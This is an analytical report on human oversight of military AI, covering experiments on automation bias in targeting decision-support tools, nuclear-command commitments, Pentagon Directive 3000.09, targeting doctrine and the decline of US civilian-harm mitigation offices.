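An Australian experiment found that trainee officers paid little attention to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how 81 trainees operated a simulated remote weapon in 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels imitating image-recognition software. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

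Correct labels did not measurably improve the trainees' decisions, even though the trainees had room to improve. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the approaching person held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person held a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, whom they should have spared.

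Participants may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong. The sample was also small, so a useful effect could have gone undetected. For the same clips, the estimates are compatible with correct labels lowering a 50 percent chance of a right decision to roughly 40 percent or raising it to roughly 60 percent.

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They rebuilt the interface of a real decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause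 heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

This and the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other and Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably incorrect. Someone may be cautious when weighing a scenario in an experiment but approve almost everything during a war, with a long queue of targets and a commander who wants them struck.

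The Israeli experiments compared approval rates and did not test whether people caught errors. Reviewers who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes will probably stop some unlawful ones, but they could also reject a correct warning that a building is a school.

### Explanations and claims of reliability

When Shereshevsky and his colleagues gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared. They conclude that explanations lead people to evaluate the system's advice more thoughtfully.

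For the people near a target, it matters whether an explanation helps reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation that made every AI target look more convincing would also close the gap, but it would weaken the review. A better test would give some participants correct recommendations and others wrong ones, with and without explanations, and measure whether the explanations reduced approval of the wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or demand too much mental effort. The most effective designs made users verify the output independently.

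Claims about a tool's reliability can also sway reviewers. Cadets at West Point switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in testing. The matched civilians showed no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust, since a tested system deserves more confidence.

In this experiment, however, the researchers had randomised which advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Real test results should be more informative, but only if the test conditions resemble those of the war. An officer who hears that Maven passed extensive testing needs to know whether any of it took place in snow or dense foliage, which reportedly hinder the system.

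Senior officers say they want military AI to be both precise and under human control. In October 2023, Lushenko asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI systems, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones.

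These are attitudes, and an officer who values human control may still exercise it badly. Adding a person does not automatically improve decisions. Lushenko cites research by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. He also cites research by Holbrook and colleagues in which people trusted AI too much when deciding whether to kill.

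### Minutes per target

Reviewers also need time. Suppose a force has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the number that the United States struck on the first day of the war with Iran, and each team works on one target at a time without a break:

minutes per target = teams × 1,440 ÷ targets

Twenty teams would have 20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes for each target.

| Teams working at once | Minutes per target | If two teams must check each target |
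|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The number of teams is an assumption. A staff of 20, the size of the Maven group in the Army exercises, could form five review teams of four, each with about seven minutes per target. If they worked 12-hour shifts, they would have half that time.

The average may make the first day look more rushed than it was, because staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Suppose they had prepared 800 of the 1,000, and one of 20 teams spent five minutes rechecking each. The rechecks would take 4,000 of the 28,800 available team-minutes, leaving 124 minutes for each of the 200 new targets.

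A target prepared in peacetime can still be wrong. The file on the school in Minab was old, and a reviewer who spent five minutes only confirming the label in the database would have approved the target. The reviewer might have noticed the football pitch by spending that time on a recent satellite image instead.

There is little experimental evidence on how much haste matters. Horowitz and Kahn found that people in the AI condition switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time. A useful experiment would give trained reviewers either seven minutes or half an hour to check the same target files, some of which would contain known mistakes.

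### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft studies did this with every participant, so neither can show how much it helps. This step may partly explain why the cadets made so few errors. On a Maven screen, by contrast, the yellow box is already around the object when the analyst first sees it. Researchers could measure the effect by showing half the participants the machine's advice first.

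A second reviewer can catch many of the errors that the first misses if their mistakes are unrelated. If each has an 8.3 percent chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, and both must approve a strike, the chance that both accept it is 0.083², or about 0.7 percent. But two officers who read the same outdated file will probably make the same mistake, so the second needs a different source of evidence. Two reviewers also reject more good advice. If each independently rejects 10 percent of sound recommendations, at least one will object to 19 percent. None of the experiments described here tested a second reviewer.

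Supervisors could also plant errors in the queue to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Twenty false files in a day of 1,000 targets would add 2 percent to the work. If reviewers caught 18 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 percent. Supervisors would therefore need several days of results to get a precise figure. They would also need a reliable way to remove the false files before anyone could order a strike on them. The aircraft and Australian studies used planted errors for research, but did not test whether routine use keeps reviewers alert.

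Reviewers may need such checks most when the tool is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and alert reviewers catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. If a better tool is wrong about only 20, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch just six, 14 get through. The tool's mistakes have fallen by 80%, but the number of wrongly approved targets has fallen by only 30%.

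### From volunteers to a targeting cell

Experiments on civilian volunteers can show that people are prone to an error and that changing the screen can make it more or less common. But as the West Point comparison suggests, volunteers are a poor guide to how often trained staff will make it. Cadets are a better guide, but they have not spent years in a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. They also point out that an army can create over-reliance by ordering staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, even if the individuals are sceptical.

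The aircraft task also makes checking easier than it often is in real targeting. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to count errors, the picture contained enough information to identify bad advice. A target file can be internally consistent and still wrong, so a reviewer could approve an unlawful strike without any automation bias.

People can also fail to act because a machine gives no warning, which researchers call an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test for it, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Staff may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike, if they relied on Maven to flag old data.

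None of the experiments tested whether reviewers notice when the software has already removed some options, a problem called the "triage trap" in War on the Rocks (2026). To test this, researchers would have to give some officers the full set of options and others only the machine's choice, then count how many in the second group asked what was missing.

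## Official statements on AI in nuclear planning and launch decisions

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but few have made a clear promise about the options those people choose from. A president could therefore keep most of these promises while choosing from a list that software had already narrowed.

### What governments have promised

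France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a July 2022 paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to work done before the decision, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile. The three governments did not say which actions are critical.

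They also declared that they do not target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. That assurance covers where missiles are aimed from day to day. American missiles, for example, have been aimed at the open ocean since 1994, but crews can switch them to stored targets within minutes, and planners still develop those targets.

President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.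 The statement covers only the decision, so either government could use AI for everything leading up to it.

The following month, a related principle became US law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act. It is now US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Congress set no similar rule for preparing those decisions, and in the same section welcomed AI as a way to make planning more efficient and reduce collateral damage.

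The Trump administration kept the human-in-the-loop principle in its May 2026 report to the next treaty conference. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the administration's promise to keep a person in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for carrying them out. Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The new wording allows no exceptions, but one person at the end of an automated chain might satisfy it, whereas the old wording required a person for each critical action. The administration may not have intended any change.

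The United States has been less consistent in its diplomacy. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, points out that a 2023 draft of a US-led declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 nuclear commitment, but the published version left it out (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

Russia's position is less clear. In December 2024 it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. In its 2026 treaty report it said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top leaders. This statement covers the whole field but contains no commitment about any particular task. The Arms Control Association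 relied on an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording is uncertain.

In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. Pakistan supports the same principle. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

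### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Members demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications. They urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that these systems could not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding.

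The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, despite their 2022 promise. So did Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and India and Pakistan seem to have done the same.

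*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology. That concern may also explain its vote on the nuclear resolution. Another possible reason is that the nuclear text covers whole command systems and invites governments to disclose how they control them. A government may want people to authorise every launch but still be unwilling to describe its command system to other countries, even when disclosure is voluntary.

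The General Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, mentioning both early warning and command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

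### The tasks that each statement covers

AI could enter nuclear operations through five kinds of work:

- Warning: software could detect launches in satellite and radar data and estimate where the missiles are heading.
- Target development: it could find new bases, track mobile missile launchers and nominate sites for attack.
- Option building: it could group targets, assign weapons and estimate damage and fallout.
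- Advice to the leader: it could summarise the situation, rank the options or recommend one.
- Transmission of the order: it could check that an order is genuine and route it to the forces.

The table applies each statement's wording to these tasks. All the statements also support human control over the leader's decision itself, at least in general terms.

| Statement | Warning | Target development | Option building | Advice | Transmission |
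|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US statute, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Probably covered | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered |
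| US treaty report, 2026 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these statements clearly covers target development or option building. The UN resolution comes close if "command, control and communications" is meant in the American sense, because the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed adapting nuclear plans as one of that system's functions. Even then, the resolution might cover changes to a plan during a war but not the target list that a staff prepared years earlier.

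### Choosing from a machine's menu

Suppose a tool screens 2,000 possible targets, keeps 300 and arranges them into three options. Officers approve the options, and in a crisis the president chooses one. Other officers confirm the order and launch the missiles. This process satisfies a narrow reading of every statement in the table, although the president never saw what the tool discarded.

The 2022 commitment could prevent this if "actions critical to informing" a decision include selecting targets. That reading is natural because the available options largely determine what a president can decide. But a government could argue that the phrase refers only to the briefing in a crisis, or that an officer's approval of the tool's list was enough human involvement.

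The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" leaves unclear whether a machine may select the targets. Under the 2012 wording quoted by the Arms Control Association, a weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A machine-selected target list would seem to fail this test, but a lawyer could reply that the president selects the targets by choosing an option, even without knowing what most of them are.

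Several writers see more danger in this kind of assistance than in a machine launching missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers autonomous launch unlikely in most countries, but expects national leaders to receive more and more advice from AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not hand over launch decisions, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. According to War on the Rocks, preventing a machine from seizing control does little to stop unintended launches.

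Kimball wants states not to use AI to select targets for war plans or to choose new targets during a nuclear war. He also wants them to physically disconnect early warning algorithms from launch authority. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a US Senate committee's draft would ban AI only from the decision to launch, while a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban it from nuclear targeting.

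A ban on AI in target selection would be hard to define. If software detects a new missile silo in a satellite image and an analyst adds the silo to the target list, the software has helped to choose a target. Foreign inspectors could count silos, but they could not easily tell how a military staff had chosen its aim points. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that international limits on AI are difficult to verify and suggests that states also restrict themselves to manage the risks. A workable rule might allow software to find sites but require people to record why each one belongs in the plan.

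### Where Strategic Command wants AI

US Strategic Command has described its plans for AI mainly in general terms. In October 2024 its commander said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", and he saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". In March 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

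Interpreting data could support warning, target development or routine work such as maintenance. Kimball's quotations from the two commanders do not show whether software nominates nuclear targets or builds options. Correll's phrase "now integral" is evidence that the command already uses AI, but it comes from a statement to Congress about readiness, not a technical account of how the command's tools work.

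Combining conventional and nuclear forces would affect option building more directly. A planner might find that a conventional missile could destroy a radar previously assigned a nuclear weapon, which would spare people downwind from fallout. Kimball fears that connecting the conventional and nuclear command systems would create new dangers. For example, the United States might mistake an enemy cyberattack on the conventional system for an attack on its nuclear forces.

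### What AI could improve

Faster analysis could give a leader more time. If a president wants to decide before enemy missiles arrive, a simple calculation is

time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − transmission and launch

With invented figures for a long-range missile, the president might have 30 − 2 − 5 − 6 − 7 = 10 minutes. If AI cut assessment and briefing to three minutes each, the president would have 15. For a missile from a nearby submarine with a 12-minute flight, even the faster process would leave 12 − 2 − 3 − 3 − 7 = −3 minutes, so the president could not respond before it hit and would have to rely on weapons that survived.

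The president would have longer to think about the warning, but it would have received less scrutiny. Two of the five minutes saved in the first case came from assessment, the step in which officers might discover that the warning was false.

Software could also make limited options easier to prepare. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy they had no effective way to rework the SIOP quickly. A tool that could reassign bombers and missiles in minutes might let a president spare a country that had just left the war. But as with Kaysen's smaller attack, a president might be more willing to order a strike that looks limited.

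Better fallout estimates are another possible benefit. Unlike the method behind SIOP-62, a modern model could use the day's forecast and count every weapon. Suppose fallout in a neutral country from a planned attack would stay below the permitted dose under average winds but exceed it on 40 days of the year. The model could identify those days, and planners could change the attack.

Much of that calculation requires only ordinary physics and fast computers, although machine learning could speed it up. The calculation protects the neutral country only if someone has told planners to respect the limit. AI will reduce collateral damage, as Congress hopes, only if planners have the same instruction.

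### Rare events and little time to check

Nobody has data on a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so engineers would have to train and test a tool partly on exercises and simulations. If those rest on a mistaken assumption about how an enemy behaves, the tool could pass every test and still fail in a crisis.

The rarity of attacks also makes warnings difficult to interpret. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once a minute and gives a false alarm in only one check out of a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system would produce about 0.53 false alarms a year, or roughly one every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the system never misses one, the share of alarms that are real is

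0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.526) = about 0.2 percent

Almost every alarm would be false, even from such an accurate system. Engineers could measure the false alarm rate over years of peacetime data, but they have no recordings of real mass attacks to measure how often the system would miss one.

Kimball also lists the dangers of cyberattacks, data corrupted by an enemy, unpredictable behaviour by language models and automation bias. He cites a warning by Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that software combining many sources "may create false confidence in the information" that reaches leaders.

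A leader with ten minutes to decide could not check how a tool had ranked hundreds of targets. Asking the tool again might not help, because the language models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers. Staff would have to test a planning tool in peacetime, and a president would need a way to reject its advice without losing the ability to respond.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

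On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live warning system, and screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and within minutes judged the alarm false.

The officers caught the error because they could consult sensors that the test data had not affected. If software merged the data from every sensor into one picture and staff saw only that picture, they might have nothing to compare it with. However, a program that compared the screens with the original signals might have found the discrepancy sooner, though this benefit would depend on keeping the program separate from the system that produced the alarm.

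On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and had not fully trusted the new satellite system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

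Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the warning. The account also relies heavily on his own recollections. But his reasoning shows the value of a reviewer who knows something the machine's analysis leaves out. An officer who trusted the system more might have accepted the warning, and the West Point cadets deferred more often to a tool described as extensively tested.

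These two cases cannot show how often human checks succeed. People caught both errors, but people had also designed the Soviet satellites and run the American computers.

### The Soviet dead hand

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes it as barely algorithmic. Once someone had activated it in a crisis, the system would check for signs of nuclear explosions if it lost contact with the Kremlin. Command rockets could then fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

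Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the last step in a Perimeter launch. Some describe an automatic launch, but Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, said that officers in a protected bunker made the final decision. He also argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, and the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the attack was real.

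According to Yarynich, Perimeter had a human in the loop, but the officers in the bunker could do little more than launch or refuse. They had no contact with their leaders and no practical way to remove a city or an uninvolved country from the stored plan.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, a system meant to work after Russia's highest leaders are dead, was still in service. Russia's 2026 promise of strict oversight by those leaders is difficult to apply to Perimeter. They would have to exercise that oversight beforehand, when they approved the targets and decided who could activate the system.

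## Records of executive oversight: directives, doctrine and civilian-harm offices

The United States also controls its autonomous weapons mainly in advance, by deciding which ones its forces may develop and use. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It applies to weapons rather than to software that only proposes targets, so the Pentagon relies mostly on doctrine, lawyers and civilian-harm staff to catch that software's mistakes.

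### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model is not, so a missile sent to hunt for any tank of that model would be autonomous.

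The directive bans neither kind, but most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or request instructions if it cannot. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they look for realistic tests, trained operators and a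 completed legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

### An undefined standard

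Both editions of the directive require designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained.

American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. Flexibility is useful because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles cannot approve every shot, while a staff choosing buildings to bomb next month has time to study each one. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may approve, so a reviewer who objected to spending only 20 seconds on each target could not cite a provision that forbids it.

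### Why targeting software mostly falls outside

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the equipment and people they need to be self-sufficient. Maven carries no weapon, and an aircraft can drop a bomb without it.

The directive does cover some decision support, such as software in a weapon system that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks those already selected. But if the operator still decides what to engage, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review.

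Suppose Maven proposes 200 buildings as targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Guided missiles then fly to the approved coordinates. Under the directive, every target would count as selected by an operator, so neither the software nor the missiles would need the review.

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense. One directive need not cover everything, and the Pentagon also has five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, which call for systems that are traceable, are reliable and can be switched off by people. These principles also apply to decision-support tools, but they do not require three senior officials to approve a tool before anyone uses it.

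The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon strikes people or objects that its commanders did not mean to target. The accident in Minab was of a different kind. The missiles apparently hit what they were aimed at, and testing them would not have revealed an outdated file.

### The rewrite

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The Cipher Brief reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were machines that search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that might have 90 seconds to hit a missile. Both examples support giving weapons more freedom when people have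 no time to act, but they aren't useful for deciding how carefully someone should check a list of buildings.

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive, and must review it every year. Tan had argued for a limited revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

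By early December there was no public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued a new edition. It may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it. Meanwhile it was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to take charge of the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

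Other parts of the June memorandum could matter more for decision-support tools. Trump ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. Both could apply to a program like Maven even though it is not a weapon. The memorandum also calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it does not specify when during an attack they must be able to do so.

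At the same time, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate a planned strike's collateral damage without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This was one of the few American rules written specifically for a decision-support task, so the new policy is worth checking for a similar one when it appears.

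The memorandum leaves accountability for military AI within the chain of command and gives outside regulators no role, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Doctrine affects targeting software more directly, because staff follow it when they build target lists. The revision the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes several passages.

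This chapter contains the line about systems "where AI initiates actions". It also states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix warns that automation cannot replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

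These passages are compatible if the warning is about today's tools and the vision about later ones. Staff still need to know what caution means in practice, such as how many sources to check or when to reject a recommendation. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

The doctrine does not by itself permit fielding a weapon that attacks on its own initiative. Even with a person watching, such a weapon would need the senior review under the 2023 directive unless it qualified for an exemption. "Actions" could also include steps that need no such review, such as sending a drone to look at a suspicious vehicle.

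The doctrine also contains new material on reducing civilian harm, and suggests using AI to check that data from several sources agree. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically check a target against public websites such as Google Maps. Such a check could have caught the mistake in Minab.

### Testers and lawyers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests, and helps monitor whether later changes require new tests. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office's staff cut by about half in May 2025, saying this would remove redundant work.

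The same request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, from $225 million to about $55 billion. Other parts of the military also do some testing, so these figures do not show how much testing would go undone. Still, the independent testing office could not examine many more weapons as closely as before if its budget were cut to a third. The cut is only proposed, and a Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office more work on autonomous systems.

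Hegseth also removed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the president's orders. The removals may make junior lawyers more reluctant to object to a target, even though the legal duties have not changed and the new chief lawyers may give the same advice as the old ones.

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth said that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is reasonable when drones are attacking troops, and shooting one down usually endangers few civilians. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to targeting software, reviewers would have to justify rejections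 in writing but perhaps not approvals.

### The civilian-harm plan

The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 was the most ambitious American effort to prevent targeting mistakes. The Pentagon adopted it after press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was supposed to finish by September 2025.

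The plan put specialists inside the regional commands. Some mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on. Others formed red teams to challenge a staff's assumptions, including that a building is correctly identified in its file. After a strike, assessment teams investigated reports of harm. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the commands, and Congress made the center a legal requirement. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to CIVIC (2024), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

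The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that seven of the plan's 11 objectives had been mostly complete and four partly complete in February 2025 (an appendix gives six and five). The department had not fully implemented any of them by the September 2025 deadline.

Some of the failures predated the Trump administration. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, in the last year of the plan. The committee held its seventh and final meeting that month.

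In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. The Army also proposed abolishing the plan and the department's civilian-harm policy. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025.

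The inspector general gave no overall figure for the lost staff. In Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, CIVIC said that staffing had fallen to 10 percent of its original level. The center had shrunk from nearly 40 people to seven, and the team at Central Command from about ten to one. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, while the Pentagon had earlier estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. CIVIC campaigns for these programmes, but its figures are consistent with the inspector general's account.

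Pentagon officials dispute that they are breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department had appointed the required senior official and that the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and the center to perform specific tasks. The inspector general's reading is stronger, since an office with seven employees and no database can exist without doing its job. Colby refused to write a compliance plan, so the recommendation remained unresolved. He expected a review of the department's policy to be finished by the end of 2026.

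Colby's office would not let the inspector general's evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the system that tracked the plan's progress. A former head of harm assessments at the center told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

The consequences were visible the day the report came out, when senators asked Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether his staff had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said they had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack. One investigator working two 12-hour days would have had 36 minutes for each of 40 reports. Cooper probably had more than one investigator, and comparing a report with a strike log may be quick,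 but finding out what a bomb did to the people nearby takes longer.

A full team might not have saved the school in Minab, because ten people could not have rechecked 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But the team could have spent the months before the war looking for homes, clinics and schools beside Iranian bases.

### The Pentagon's answer

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

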